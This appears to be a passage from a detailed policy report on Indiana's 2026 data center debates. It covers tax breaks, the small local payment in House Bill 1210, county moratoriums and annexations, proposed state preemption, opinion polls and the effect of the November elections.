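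The data centers may still have added some jobs, since 50 new jobs in a county with 100,000 workers would be only 0.05% of employment, which is very hard to detect. The data also ended in 2023 or 2024, before companies had built most of the largest AI campuses. Hicks wrote that Indiana's data centers did not yet vary enough in location and timing for a similar study. He considers statewide incentives unjustifiable and sees little support for local ones, but he thinks local governments should decide for themselves whether to offer them.

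Critics sometimes give construction jobs too little weight. A large campus can take years to build, and Meta's project in Lebanon could employ up to 4,000 construction workers at its peak. But a county that grants a 30-year abatement to get those jobs will still be giving up tax revenue long after most of the workers have left.

### Why the 2026 local payment law pays so little

Republican lawmakers tried to give local governments a more direct reason to approve data centers. In January 2026 Representative Ed Soliday, who had sponsored the 2019 exemption, proposed that companies pay local governments a share of their tax savings on equipment. The idea later moved into House Bill 1210. Indiana Capital Chronicle's *That 1% incentive to encourage data center approvals?* describes how the payment changed:

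| Version | Basis of the payment | On $500 million of electricity a year | On $5 billion of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soliday, January | 1% of sales tax saved on equipment | Nothing | $3.5 million |
| Senate, February 24 | At least 1% of spending on both | At least $5 million a year | At least $50 million |
| Final, February 27 | Up to 1% of sales tax saved on electricity | Up to $350,000 a year | Nothing |

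The Senate version applied the 1% figure to a company's power bill, while the final version applied it to the sales tax the company saves. The sales tax on a $500 million power bill would be $35 million. One percent of that saving is $350,000, compared with the $5 million owed under the Senate version. The company would keep at least $34.65 million of its savings each year.

Lobbyists for data center companies objected to the Senate version in private meetings with lawmakers. They said companies already negotiated payments with local governments and that a mandatory charge would make Indiana less competitive. The Data Center Coalition also cited a study it had commissioned, which credited the industry's expansion in Indiana with over $327 million in state and local taxes in 2023. Soliday said he had already decided that the Senate's payment was too high.

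Under the final law, a company pays every quarter for as long as its exemption lasts. The county or city can choose how to spend the money. The Indiana Department of Revenue's *2026 Legislative Synopsis* (2026) describes a payment of "not more than 1%" and mentions no minimum. The rule covers only data centers that receive both their local permit and their state exemption certificate after June 30, 2026, so Amazon owes nothing under it for its existing exemption.

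Representative Craig Snow, the bill's lead sponsor, acknowledged that the payment was "really just not a lot" and doubted that it would change many minds. He hoped it would at least set up a framework for later payments. Ben Inskeep of the Citizens Action Coalition called the provision "toothless." The payment is small compared with ordinary property tax. Kokomo expects at least $44 million a year from Digital Realty, more than 100 times the maximum payment on a $500 million power bill.

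### Local governments ask for better terms

A 2025 property tax law, Senate Bill 1, has made local officials more reluctant to give up revenue. The state's Legislative Services Agency expects the law to cost cities and counties more than $1.4 billion in property tax by the end of 2028. St. Joseph County is projected to lose $100 million, which Figg gave as a major reason for regretting the Amazon vote. The same losses could make a county more willing to accept a data center, provided the company pays its taxes.

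In October 2026, Kokomo announced that Digital Realty wanted to build a 476-acre campus and would receive no local tax abatement. Mayor Tyler Moore said the city had "rolled the dice" by setting this condition, which Digital Realty accepted. Residents did not want to subsidize data centers, and Moore thought the permanent jobs were too few to justify a tax break.

The city expects between $44 million and $55 million a year in property tax after the project is completed in 2033. Every school district in the county would get some of that money, and the city might be able to drop a recently introduced trash fee. The campus doesn't exist yet, so the actual revenue will depend on how much of it Digital Realty builds and how much equipment it installs.

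Under its original agreement in the city of La Porte, Microsoft would have paid no property tax on its $1 billion campus. It would instead have paid the city's redevelopment commission and the local school district $100 million over 40 years, an average of $2.5 million a year. Microsoft announced in January 2026 that it would stop seeking local abatements for its projects, and it has since agreed to pay its full property tax in La Porte. The school district will get 15% of the money. Microsoft is also planning a 900-acre campus in Granger, in St. Joseph County, without a local abatement.

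After learning about La Porte, Figg and three other council members asked Amazon to reconsider its deal with the county, but the company wasn't open to the idea. Figg said he didn't blame Amazon, because the county had signed a contract.

Meta may change its agreement in Lebanon but would keep its main tax breaks. The company has a 100% tax abatement on equipment for 35 years and a 50% abatement on its buildings for ten. In return, it has promised more than $75 million for water and wastewater infrastructure, about $45 million for roads, and $1 million a year for 20 years to help make energy affordable in Boone County.

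Meta had also agreed to pay Lebanon $1.5 million a year for each phase of the campus it completed. Under an October 2026 proposal, it would instead pay $7.5 million a year from the start, the same amount it would have paid after completing five phases. If Meta builds all five, the city would get the money sooner but would not end up with a larger annual payment. The new terms would also protect the city if Meta built fewer phases than planned. City officials want to use the money to reduce homeowners' property tax bills in 2027.

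Justin Ross, a public finance economist at Indiana University, said many local officials did not understand their bargaining power when data centers first arrived. He thinks they now have the advantage because demand for AI is surging and fewer counties allow data centers. Governor Mike Braun opposes local tax abatements for data centers.

Kokomo and Granger show that some companies will agree to build without a local abatement, but not that they would also give up the state's sales tax exemption, which remains available to qualifying projects. A company might accept a full property tax bill partly because it expects to save so much in sales tax on servers and electricity.

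In Indianapolis, the Metropolitan Development Commission approved $240 million in tax breaks for Sabey's Decatur Township campus in September. In November, a City-County Council committee recommended rejecting about $113 million in tax breaks for DC Blox's two buildings on the east side, and the company dropped its request in early December. WBAA reported that this left the project uncertain. If DC Blox builds anyway, it will be hard to argue that it needed the tax breaks. If it leaves, other cities will have some evidence that smaller developers need tax breaks more than Microsoft does, although DC Blox might also leave because of the lawsuit over its zoning approval.

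## Have the restrictions stopped projects or moved them?

County restrictions are known to have held up very few data center projects, partly because most of the early moratoriums covered in Moratorium Nation were in counties with no known proposal for them to block.

It may still have discouraged companies that had not announced their plans. Citizens Action Coalition's *Citizen Power* (2026) reports that the Posey County commissioners admitted signing a non-disclosure agreement with a data center developer, and that farmers in several communities had been approached about selling their land. If a county in that position adopted a moratorium and the developer quietly left, the public might never learn about the project.

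### How many proposals have failed?

WFYI reported that no state agency has to track data center construction. The most detailed public count comes from the Citizens Action Coalition, which opposes the current build-out and has called for a moratorium since October 2024. Its program director, Ben Inskeep, gave one tally in February 2026, in *AI Data Centers*, and another in July, in *Data Centers in Indiana and Surrounding States*.

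| Status of proposals | To January 13, 2026 | To June 26, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 31 | 31 |
| Under construction or operating | 5 | 7 |
| Withdrawn or defeated | 13 | 18 |
| Total given | 49 | 57 |
| Counties with moratoriums or bans | 4 | 20 |

The June categories add up to 56, so either the total is wrong or one project is missing from the breakdown.

The coalition had counted 13 of the 18 failures when only four counties had moratoriums. Moratorium Nation lists five counties with moratoriums by that date, of which only White County had a known data center proposal. County moratoriums therefore probably caused at most one of the first 13 failures.

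The failure rate also stayed the same as restrictions spread. As of January, 18 projects had either failed or started construction, and 13 of them (72%) had failed. As of June, 18 of 25 had failed, also 72%. If moratoriums were causing many projects to fail, that share should have gone up.

But the tally is a poor measure of a moratorium's effect. A project on hold stays in the "proposed" row unless the developer gives up, and a project that has zoning approval but hasn't broken ground may be counted there too. The numbers are also small, and many of the moratoriums were only a few months old in June.

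There is no later breakdown to check this against. In an August commentary, *Data centers unifying Hoosiers in opposition*, Inskeep (2026) wrote that dozens of counties had passed moratoriums or bans and that "nearly as many" proposals had failed in two years. ERI counted 27 counties with moratoriums or bans that month, so he may have meant that the number of failed proposals was in the low twenties.

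#### Counting megawatts instead of projects

Failed projects outnumber those under construction or operating by more than two to one, but the comparison could be very different by size. In December the coalition examined 11 data centers that had signed contracts with electric companies or were about to. It estimated that they would draw 10,315 megawatts by 2032, equal to 52% of the state's peak demand in 2025, according to Odendahl (2026), in *‘CLIMATE HARM’*.

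The 18 failed projects would have needed to average about 570 megawatts each to match that. Google's withdrawn project in Indianapolis was about 400 megawatts. Nobody has published a total for all 18, so it is unclear whether opponents have stopped more capacity than companies are building.

### What stopped the failed projects?

Most of them seem to have failed over rezoning. Fortune (2026) reported on January 3 that Bryce Gustafson, an organizer at the coalition, had counted more than a dozen Indiana projects that had lost rezoning petitions. The coalition's full list of failures ten days later was about as long. "Lost" must include withdrawals, since some developers, including Google, withdrew before a final vote.

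Clinton County's commissioners voted 3–0 against rezoning about 715 acres of farmland near Frankfort for a data center, after hearing mostly negative comments from the public. The county's plan commission had recommended the rezoning on January 6, 2026. Commissioner Kevin Myers said a majority of residents were clearly opposed, according to WIBC's *Clinton County Commissioners Reject Rezoning Proposal for Data Center*. Nobody can submit a similar request for 12 months.

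For this site, the refusal worked much like a one-year moratorium, but the county didn't have to adopt a new law. A moratorium would also have covered every other site in the county's jurisdiction.

Other developers gave up before a vote. In Chesterton, in northwest Indiana, former schoolteacher Wendy Reigel organized against a data center planned next to her home. InkFreeNews reported that the developer, Provident Realty Advisors of Dallas, had withdrawn by June 2024. The first county moratorium in Indiana came eight months later.

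#### Projects that may come back

Some withdrawals may be temporary. In May 2025, Surge Development withdrew a rezoning request for a 775-acre complex in Hancock County, but its principal, Chris King, hoped to rework the proposal, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Developer withdraws plans for massive Hancock County data center* (2025).

Neighbors' opposition led American Tower to withdraw its data center request in Pike Township, in Indianapolis, in early 2026. The company said it would wait for the city's new zoning rules before considering future projects, according to Axios' *As another data center stalls, Indiana lawmakers try to sweeten the pot* (2026). Six months later the city adopted a moratorium through 2027, which could keep the company waiting much longer than it expected.

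The projects most likely to have been held up by a county moratorium are the ones near Wolcott, in White County, and near Akron, in Fulton County. White County has since replaced its moratorium with permanent rules, so a developer there can apply again. Fulton County's moratorium still applies to Decennial Group's 500-megawatt proposal, but the company may not have given up. The September issue of *Citizen Power* lists a proposed 400-megawatt battery that would serve Decennial, "possibly" for the Fulton County site.

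### How projects go ahead in restricted counties

A restriction usually applies to new requests, so projects with earlier approval can continue. For this reason, the Indianapolis moratorium did not stop the Sabey, Metrobloks and DC Blox projects. A developer with a vested right can also continue under the old rules, even without a final permit. Microsoft's campus in Granger was under construction by August 2026, a month before the St. Joseph County Council asked for a ban on later hyperscale projects.

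Approved campuses can also grow. In Michigan City, Google applied for a state air permit to double its critical backup generators to 132, to accommodate a second building. The city is in LaPorte County, which had adopted its data center ordinance in May.

That ordinance would not have applied to Google anyway because, as Gallenberger reported, it doesn't cover cities. For the same reason, Boone County's moratorium doesn't apply to Meta's campus in the city of Lebanon, where Meta expects to use up to 1,000 megawatts. Boone County therefore counts as restricted even though one of the state's largest data centers is being built there.

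Some cities have closed this route. By September 2026, Charlestown, Ingalls, Jeffersonville, Merrillville, New Albany and Valparaiso had moratoriums of their own, according to the coalition. A county and its cities would need to act together to pause data centers throughout the county.

#### How Shelbyville annexed a data center site

A developer whose land is outside a city can ask the city to annex it. If the city agrees, the land leaves the county's zoning jurisdiction, and the city council decides what the owner may build.

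Prologis, a San Francisco real estate company, wanted 429 acres of mostly agricultural land east of Shelbyville. The data center campus would cover more than 575 acres, including land the city already owned. On January 5, 2026, the city council held a hearing and gave the annexation initial approval, 5–1 with one abstention (WIBC's *Shelbyville Council Votes to Pass Annex Plans on Proposed Data Center*). Two days later, the city's plan commission recommended against the zoning request.

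In *Opposition grows against proposed data center in Shelby County*, Pennisi reports that organizer Connie Lindsay said more than 6,700 people had signed a petition against the project. That is about a third of Shelbyville's 19,500 residents, though some signers may live outside the city. The council voted 6–0 to postpone its decision and expected to take it up again on February 18.

The county adopted its own moratorium on February 23, while the annexation was still undecided, but this did not affect Prologis. By late April the council had approved both the annexation and the rezoning 4–2, again with one abstention, against the plan commission's advice (Shelby County Post's *Shelbyville Common Council approves annexation rezoning of land for proposed data center*).

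According to a presentation at the meeting, the city would receive $500 million in additional tax revenue over 20 years. That averages $25 million a year, or almost $1,300 per resident, which helps explain why a council might accept a project that so many people oppose. People just outside the city could live closer to the campus than most Shelbyville residents do, but they can't vote for the council.

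The annexation petition has a 2025 case number in the minutes of the Shelbyville Plan Commission, so the landowners filed it before the county imposed its moratorium, and Prologis was not trying to escape the restriction. But a later developer could use annexation to get around a county moratorium if the site is close enough to a city that wants the project.

The campus is not certain to be built, either. WRTV's *Shelbyville city council advances plans for multibillion-dollar data center* reported that the city still had to review site plans, coordinate utilities and approve noise measures. As of January, Prologis had not named a tenant.

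An annexation in Kentucky could go further, moving a proposed data center from a county moratorium to no local zoning at all. In August 2026, Mercer County paused data center applications on its unincorporated land for a year. The small city of Burgin was considering an annexation that would double its size and take in farmland where Panattoni wants to build a hyperscale data center. Burgin has no planning and zoning rules, according to WVXU's *A Kentucky county passes a data center moratorium* (2026). The city council had voted 3–2 for the annexation on first reading but had not adopted it.

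### Have developers moved to other places?

There is no well-documented case of a developer leaving an Indiana county because of a restriction and building the same project somewhere else. Such a move is plausible because a company that needs land and power can look in the next county. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* warns that local moratoriums may push data centers into neighboring areas with weaker protections. Its example is a project by Elon Musk's company xAI that moved from Memphis, Tennessee, to neighboring Mississippi, but the guide describes local "pushback" in Memphis, not a moratorium.

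Google was pursuing data center sites in Indianapolis and in Monrovia, in neighboring Morgan County, at the same time. The Morgan County commissioners rezoned the Monrovia site in February 2025, and Google withdrew from Indianapolis that September. Google is now planning a campus in Monrovia, but because it was already pursuing that site, this is not an example of a project moving from one county to another.

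Decennial's proposed battery is more ambiguous. It would be in Pike County, in southwestern Indiana, far from the company's Fulton County site. Residents of Pike County have been organizing against data centers, so the battery could be for a second project there. Even if it is, Decennial might have wanted both sites from the start.

A failed project doesn't necessarily deter other developers from a county. In Hancock County, EQT Real Estate filed a letter of intent for a 130-acre campus about a year after Surge withdrew a much larger proposal.

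The restrictions had not driven developers out of Indiana by the summer of 2026 either. The coalition's count of proposals rose by eight between January and June, while the number of counties with moratoriums or bans rose from four to 20. The number of proposals might have grown faster without the restrictions, and companies may have responded more strongly after June, when many more counties acted.

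### Do restrictions help the counties that stay open?

Indiana Public Media reported that the economist Justin Ross thinks local officials now have more bargaining power than developers, partly because of the restrictions. When fewer counties are open to data centers, a developer is less able to make them compete on tax breaks and has to accept more of their demands. If Ross is right, a county that bans data centers gives its neighbors bargaining power that it does not gain itself.

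Kokomo's deal with Digital Realty fits this explanation, since the city refused to grant any local abatement in October 2026, when 36 counties had moratoriums or bans. The better terms La Porte got from Microsoft fit less well, because the company gave up local abatements in January, when only about five Indiana counties had moratoriums. Google also said it would not ask for tax breaks on a project in Minnesota. Nationwide public anger about subsidies could explain both companies' decisions without any shortage of sites in Indiana.

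The evidence from Indianapolis is mixed. DC Blox dropped its request for tax breaks on its estimated $1.4 billion project days before a council vote (Indianapolis Business Journal's *East-side data center withdraws $113M tax-abatement request* (2026)). But the city had approved Sabey's tax breaks a month after its moratorium began. Officials may choose not to use a strong bargaining position, and they have little leverage over a company that has already signed an agreement. Amazon, for example, declined to reopen its agreement with St. Joseph County.

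To test Ross's claim, researchers would need the terms of every local deal, including those that fell through. They could compare the share of property tax that each place gave up, and the payments it received per megawatt, before and after nearby counties adopted restrictions. If the claim is right, terms should improve most where a developer lost the most alternatives. If they improved equally in places whose neighbors adopted no restrictions, then public opposition, the 2025 property tax law or company policy would be a better explanation.

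### How to measure the effect on projects

A simple comparison of proposals before and after a restriction would be misleading, because demand for data centers is growing everywhere. Comparing a restricted county with its neighbors creates another problem if projects move next door. Suppose researchers measured new proposals in three equally large groups of counties:

| Hypothetical group | Year before | Year after | Change |
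|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted counties | 1,000 MW | 600 MW | −400 MW |
| Unrestricted neighbors | 1,000 MW | 1,500 MW | +500 MW |
| Unrestricted counties farther away | 1,000 MW | 1,200 MW | +200 MW |

If the distant counties grew at the normal rate, the restricted counties would have reached 1,200 megawatts without the restrictions, so they lost 600 megawatts, not 400. Their neighbors gained 300 megawatts more than expected, so half of the lost capacity moved next door and the other half was either not built or went farther away. Comparing the restricted counties only with their neighbors would give a loss of 900 megawatts, because it would count the displaced projects twice.

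The method assumes that the groups would have grown at the same rate without restrictions. That is doubtful in Indiana, where some counties adopted restrictions because a developer had arrived and others had never attracted one. Researchers could partly correct for this by matching counties with similar land, transmission lines and earlier proposals. They would also need to distinguish between moratoriums, bans and regulatory ordinances, and record whether each site was inside a city.

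Weighting projects by megawatts keeps a small server building from counting as much as Amazon's 2,250-megawatt campus in New Carlisle. But one campus that size could determine the result, so a good study would also report the number of projects. It would also follow each project from its first filing to its power contract and construction, since developers can announce more capacity than they build.

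Much of the data needed to answer this question exists. The coalition publishes a spreadsheet of proposals, ERI tracks the restrictions, and developers file state air permit applications for their generators. It is harder to tell a delay from a cancellation. A six-month moratorium may only delay an application, and researchers can't know which happened until developers have had a few years to come back.

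## Could the state overrule the counties?

The Indiana General Assembly gave counties their zoning power by statute, so it can take some of it back the same way, which is called preemption. In early 2026 the state House passed a limited form of preemption for data centers, but the provision died after it reached the Senate. By early December there was no public sign of a new bill to override county restrictions, and the November elections had made one harder to pass.

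A preemption law could prohibit bans, limit how long moratoriums last, or allow data centers on certain land regardless of county zoning. It could also set statewide standards and either allow or forbid stricter county standards. If the state set a nighttime noise limit of 50 decibels, for example, Elkhart County could adopt its proposed limit of 45 only if the law allowed stricter limits. Otherwise the limit there would be 50, and companies could put loud cooling equipment closer to the property line.

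### What House Bill 1333 would have allowed

House Bill 1333 would have let developers build data centers, solar farms and other large projects on lower-quality farmland without the usual local zoning process or public hearings, WBAA reported. A data center there would have been a "permitted use," so its developer could have skipped the rezoning petition, the plan commission's hearing and the commissioners' vote.

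*House bill could benefit communities hosting data centers* (Baumgarth, 2026) reports that the House passed the farmland provision on February 2, in a bill that also required data centers to share 1% of their sales tax savings with local governments. The bill would give local governments some money but take away their power to refuse certain projects. Kerwin Olson, executive director of the Citizens Action Coalition, said it would "eviscerate" local control. Other critics said it would shut residents out of decisions about local land.

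The bill's sponsor, Republican Senator Eric Koch, later said the permitted-use language would "not move forward," and the bill died in committee. Only the payment survived, in a much smaller form, in House Bill 1210.

The soil test would have addressed one common objection by steering data centers away from the best cropland. But poor soil can lie next to a house or above a strained aquifer, and a soil rating doesn't measure noise. Counties with a lot of poor soil would also have lost much more control than counties with little, whatever their residents wanted.

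### The 2025 energy law as a model

Indiana already limits local moratoriums on power plants to one year, with no extensions. Lawmakers could add data centers to that section of the planning statute.

Most of the county moratoriums with known dates would fit within such a limit. Marion County's, at more than 16 months, and Franklin County's, at 14 months with its extension, would be too long. Dearborn County could not add the second year its plan commission has recommended, and Huntington County would need to set an end date for its moratorium.

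A one-year limit on moratoriums would be easier to defend than HB 1333, because counties could still write their own rules and vote against rezonings. But counties could also still ban data centers, and one that ran out of time might adopt a ban it would not otherwise have chosen. Lawmakers who wanted more data centers would probably have to restrict bans as well.

Heather Huntington, Owen County's planning administrator, had this risk in mind when she recommended an ordinance regulating data centers rather than a ban. Her approach would help if the state prohibited only bans, but it would help less against a law like HB 1333, which would have bypassed the county's zoning process even where the county had a careful ordinance.

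### What state leaders and lobby groups want

Governor Mike Braun, a Republican, supports data centers but wants companies to pay for their own power. In March 2026 he said that any data center coming to Indiana would have to provide all of its own energy, as Meta had agreed to do in Lebanon. When asked, he said he would support putting that requirement into law, according to WBAA's *Braun touts efforts to bring down energy costs following session* (2026).

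On July 23, Braun and 22 other governors signed President Donald Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge (Bonilla Muñiz, *Indiana governor signs Trump data center ratepayer protection pledge*, 2026). Signatories commit to building or buying the power plants and grid upgrades that data centers need, and to paying the full cost, according to News From The States. In November, as he prepared to announce his reelection campaign, Braun repeated that data centers should not receive local tax abatements (Indianapolis Business Journal, *Gov. Braun maintains data center support ahead of reelection announcement*, 2026).

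None of these positions would stop a county from refusing a data center. If companies paid all their power costs, counties would have one less reason to refuse. Carey Hamilton, an Indianapolis Democrat who chairs her party's House caucus, thinks the companies' assurances are inadequate. "I don't believe in promises, I believe in laws," she told reporters in March.

The new House speaker, Ben Smaltz, is a Republican from Auburn, in DeKalb County, which adopted a data center ordinance in November. In a December statement to WBAA, he said companies should pay their full energy costs, deliver savings to other customers and make long-term investments in the communities where they build. Smaltz gave no details of any bill, so it is unclear whether he would support overriding the counties.

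The Senate's new leader, Chris Garten, said he would judge every bill in 2027 partly by whether it created predictability for local governments. He said recent state policies had given them "whiplash" and that lawmakers needed to include them earlier (Indiana Public Media's *Indiana lawmakers put affordability at center of 2027 legislative agenda* (2026)). His comments seem unfavorable to a sudden state law overriding county restrictions, though a developer could argue that one set of state rules would be more predictable than 50 county ones.

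Democratic critics have focused on taxes and secrecy. Representative Ed DeLaney, who objects to the full sales tax exemption, wants a hearing with the people who wrote the December tax study. Tiffany Stoner, who won a House seat near Lebanon in November, campaigned for more local input, an end to tax breaks and a ban on non-disclosure agreements.

The Indiana Chamber of Commerce included "responsible large-scale development, including data centers" in its 2027 priorities, according to WOWO's *Indiana Chamber outlines legislative priorities for 2027*. Its president, Vanessa Green Sinders, wants to encourage the investment but said communities understandably want to know how projects will affect energy, water and other infrastructure. Levi and Dermody made the industry's case in *Crossroads of America should embrace data centers*, writing that most data centers support everyday services such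 as payroll, precision agriculture and manufacturing, and that the industry is committed to paying for its own power.

The Citizens Action Coalition wants the state to restrict data centers instead. In October 2024 it asked the legislature for a moratorium on new hyperscale data centers while lawmakers studied how to protect residents, according to Axios' *Data centers are suddenly everywhere*. Olson cited the data centers' demand for resources, their tax subsidies and the risk of much higher utility bills. The coalition has since listed costs that it says utilities are passing on to all their customers, including $216 million in network upgrades for Meta's data center in Jeffersonville and more than $400 million to connect the Google and Amazon campuses in Fort Wayne and New Carlisle.

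A statewide moratorium would overrule local governments too. In June 2026 the Jasper County commissioners unanimously approved a development agreement with Amazon for a $7 billion campus near Wheatfield, Indiana Public Media reported. The coalition's proposal would have prevented them from bringing in that project. In objecting to HB 1333, the coalition is therefore defending only a county's right to reject data centers.

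In Congress, Representative André Carson of Indianapolis has joined Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in introducing a bill for a national moratorium on AI data centers, according to WBAA.

### The campaign for uniform conditions

On September 28, 2026, the American Infrastructure Alliance (2026) announced itself as the first nationwide coalition of labor and business on data centers. Its members include OpenAI, the investment companies SoftBank and Blackstone, and the data center operator QTS. Seven unions also belong, including the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group*. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reported that the group wants to work with governments on standards for data centers.

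The alliance is starting in seven states, including Indiana. It wants large users to pay their own electricity costs, new projects to have clear environmental standards, and companies to make enforceable commitments on costs, water and community benefits. It opposes local moratoriums. Its spokesperson, Graham Newhall, argued that residents don't learn from a moratorium how officials will protect them or how the community will benefit (Indiana Public Media's *Coalition of AI giants, labor unions proposes uniform guardrails*).

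The members have a stake in this because the companies need places to build and union workers would do much of the construction. Mitch Jones of the environmental group Food & Water Watch, which wants a moratorium, says few jobs remain after construction. His group counted only 23,000 permanent data center workers nationwide as of 2024.

The alliance's conditions are also too general for a county to apply. "Clear environmental standards" could mean a noise limit of 45 decibels or 65. Franklin County's draft, by comparison, specifies how much water a data center can use per kilowatt-hour. The alliance hasn't yet given numbers, so its proposal could be stricter or weaker than an existing ordinance. The conditions Indiana Public Media listed don't include a state law against moratoriums, but uniform rules would be hard to achieve if each county could still add its own.

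#### Kokomo as a test

Indiana Public Media cited Kokomo as a sign of the alliance's growing influence. Digital Realty, which wants to build there, belongs to the alliance. Mayor Tyler Moore's rules for data centers include the alliance's conditions, and he also requires local union labor.

The alliance's influence is less certain because Moore published his rules in August, about a month before the alliance launched. He may have discussed them with future members, or he may have reached the same ideas on his own.

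Moore wrote that moratoriums "are not a plan, and, by law, they cannot last forever." Indiana has no general time limit on data center moratoriums, though a court could strike down endless renewals. His criticism is fair for a county that pauses applications and does nothing else, but not for one that uses the time to write an ordinance.

A city can negotiate strong terms for a data center and still lose residents' trust if it tells them about the project after rezoning the land. In Kokomo, clear conditions did not settle the dispute. Many residents spoke against a possible data center at public meetings, and the city council rezoned the land only days before Moore announced the project. Local Democrats say he had refused to say clearly whether a data center was coming.

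### What the polls asked

Free Press Indiana commissioned an independent firm, Bellwether Research, to poll the state by telephone and online in October. The poll, published in Indiana Public Media's *1 in 4 Indiana voters say ‘government corruption’ is top concern* (2026), has a margin of error of 3.4 percentage points. The American Infrastructure Alliance paid for an Indiana survey in August and a national one released in October. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants AI safety rules, published the fourth poll in the table as *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026).

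| Sponsor | Date in 2026 | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free Press Indiana | Oct. 8–11 | 839 likely Indiana voters | New data centers in Indiana | 18% favor, 69% oppose |
| The alliance | August | Indiana residents, number not reported | New data centers, without and with its conditions | 19% support, rising to 44% |
| The alliance | Released in October | U.S. voters, number not reported | Data centers with conditions, or a ban | 55% for conditions, 31% for a ban |
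| AI Policy Institute | June 10–11 | 1,007 likely U.S. voters | A local data center, without and with AI safety rules | 57% oppose, falling to 38% |

The Free Press Indiana question asked about new data centers in Indiana as a whole, although WBAA later described it as being about voters' own communities. Opposition to a nearby data center could be higher, since some people who accept data centers in their state would not want to live beside one. Gallup asked about data centers in people's own area and found opposition intense enough to make supporting one politically risky.

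Polling too many Democrats does not explain the Indiana result. The pollster deliberately included more Republicans to reflect the state's politics, according to Indiana Capital Chronicle's *Poll shows Democrat Beau Bayh with advantages in final weeks* (2026). Republicans and people who lean Republican made up 49% of the sample. Even if everyone else had opposed new data centers, they would account for only 51 of the 69 points of opposition. At least 18 points must have come from the Republican side, so more than a third of those voters were opposed.

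The alliance's interests don't seem to have distorted the result of its first question. It found 19% support, almost identical to the 18% in Free Press Indiana's poll. The rise to 44% is harder to interpret because respondents had to assume that the protections would exist, while a county commissioner has to judge whether a company will keep its commitments. Even with those protections, support in Indiana was short of a majority.

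The AI Policy Institute asked about different conditions, on AI safety, and opposition still fell by 19 points. People may therefore be responding more to the idea of rules than to the particular rules a sponsor proposes. A better test would describe the same project and conditions to everyone, but also tell a randomly chosen half what opponents say about enforcement. The difference between the two groups would show how well support holds up in a real dispute.

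The alliance's national question also left out temporary halts, which most of Indiana's restricted counties had chosen. It offered only conditions or an outright ban. Another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked about moratoriums in a July poll of more than 2,000 registered voters. Justice reports in *New Poll* that most respondents preferred strong rules to a freeze. But many Indiana counties use a moratorium to get time to write rules, so a voter could reasonably want both.

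Although opposition was broad, Indiana Public Media reported that few Indiana voters called data centers their top concern. In the Free Press Indiana poll, 24% named government corruption and 20% named the cost of living. But 59% were very concerned about rising energy costs, which some of them may blame on data centers.

### What the November 2026 elections showed

Democrats gained 16 seats in the Indiana House, their largest single-election gain in more than 50 years. Data centers were an issue in several of those races. In northwest Indiana, Democrat Ryan Kominakis beat Ed Soliday, the utilities committee chair who had sponsored the 2019 tax exemption, after attacking his support for the industry. Stoner, who unseated Representative Becky Cash, said data centers had "played a huge role" (Gerber 2026, *How the data center debate impacted Indiana’s election*).

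House Speaker Todd Huston also lost, to Democrat Lauren Cole, who received 51.5% of the vote. In a television ad, Democrats had blamed him for the state's data center policies but also attacked him over gas taxes and school funding (Indiana Capital Chronicle's *A look inside how Democrats made big gains in the Indiana Legislature* (2026)).

Some voters changed parties over data centers. Tim McWhirter, a lifelong Republican in Decatur Township who lives across the street from the Sabey site, was angry at how his Republican councilor, Josh Bain, had handled the project. Bain was not on the ballot, so McWhirter voted against other Republicans, he told Gabriel (2026) in *Why voters say the south side of Indy turned blue*. Other voters in the area mentioned living costs and the war with Iran.

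It is hard to say how many seats the issue decided. Mike Murphy, a former Republican legislator from Indianapolis, thought many people were voting against Trump. Democrats also lost in places where data centers should have helped them most. Carrie Syczylo, who lives in Monrovia and opposed Google's campus there, lost by a wide margin. So did Ryan Price, whose district is near Meta's data center in Jeffersonville. To separate the issue's effect from the national swing, researchers could compare precincts near proposed data centers with politically similar precincts farther away.

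The Miami County commissioner race was a more direct test, because incumbent Fred Musselman had voted for the data center ordinance. He said before the election that a win would mean he had read the community correctly. He won, but with about 45% of the vote. Jason McClure, the apple farmer who wanted to restore the moratorium, got 36%, and the Democrat got 19%. McClure thinks most of the Democrat's voters also opposed data centers. If he is right, he and the Democrat split an anti-data-center majority, but some of the Democrat's voters may have just wanted a Democrat.

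Ballot measures avoid this problem because voters decide on the policy itself. Voters in ten states considered 45 measures on data centers in the midterms, and by early the next morning 33 measures restricting them had passed, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. In Urbana, Ohio, where Thor Equities is suing over the city's moratorium, 76% voted for a ban.

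#### The votes for a preemption bill in 2027

Republicans now hold 54 of the 100 seats in the Indiana House, down from 70. A bill needs 51 votes to pass. If every Democrat opposed a preemption bill, it could lose only three Republican votes and still pass, compared with 19 before the election. In the Senate, where Republicans hold 35 of 50 seats and a bill needs 26 votes, it could lose nine.

House Democrats can also now block a bill by staying away, because Republicans no longer hold the more than two-thirds of seats that let them act without Democrats present. For now, both parties are publicly promising to cooperate. WBAA's *Indiana lawmakers face significant changes in the upcoming legislative session* (2026) reported that the House would return on January 11, 2027, and the Senate on January 19.

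### Which decisions should the state make?

The argument for state rules is strongest where a data center's effects cross county lines, as they do with the cost of power. State standards could also protect people county rules don't cover, including those in the ten counties without zoning and those living just outside a city that annexes a site. Small counties would not have to write technical rules alone.

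Local officials have a better claim than the state to decide where a data center goes. They know which roads flood and which wells run low, and the people who will hear the cooling fans can vote them out. The state collects income tax from a project wherever it is built in Indiana, so it has less reason to care about a particular neighborhood. Residents also have reason to doubt the state because lawmakers recently cut the local payments in HB 1210 after private meetings with industry lobbyists.

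Local accountability has limits. In Jasper County, Shawna Reid wanted to vote against Commissioner Rein Bontreger over the Amazon agreement, but he was running unopposed. She is asking legislators to pass a law letting voters remove commissioners for serious misconduct before their terms end.

The state could set minimum rules on power costs, water reporting and secrecy while leaving counties free to refuse projects. Braun's proposal on energy and Stoner's on non-disclosure agreements would both work this way. HB 1333 took the opposite approach, removing local decisions without adding comparable statewide protections.

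The case for overriding the counties would be stronger if nearly all of them refused data centers. Indiana would then have something close to a statewide ban that the legislature had not voted for, even if the state needed some data centers. That had not happened by late 2026. Companies were still proposing projects, and places such as Kokomo and Jasper County were willing to accept them.
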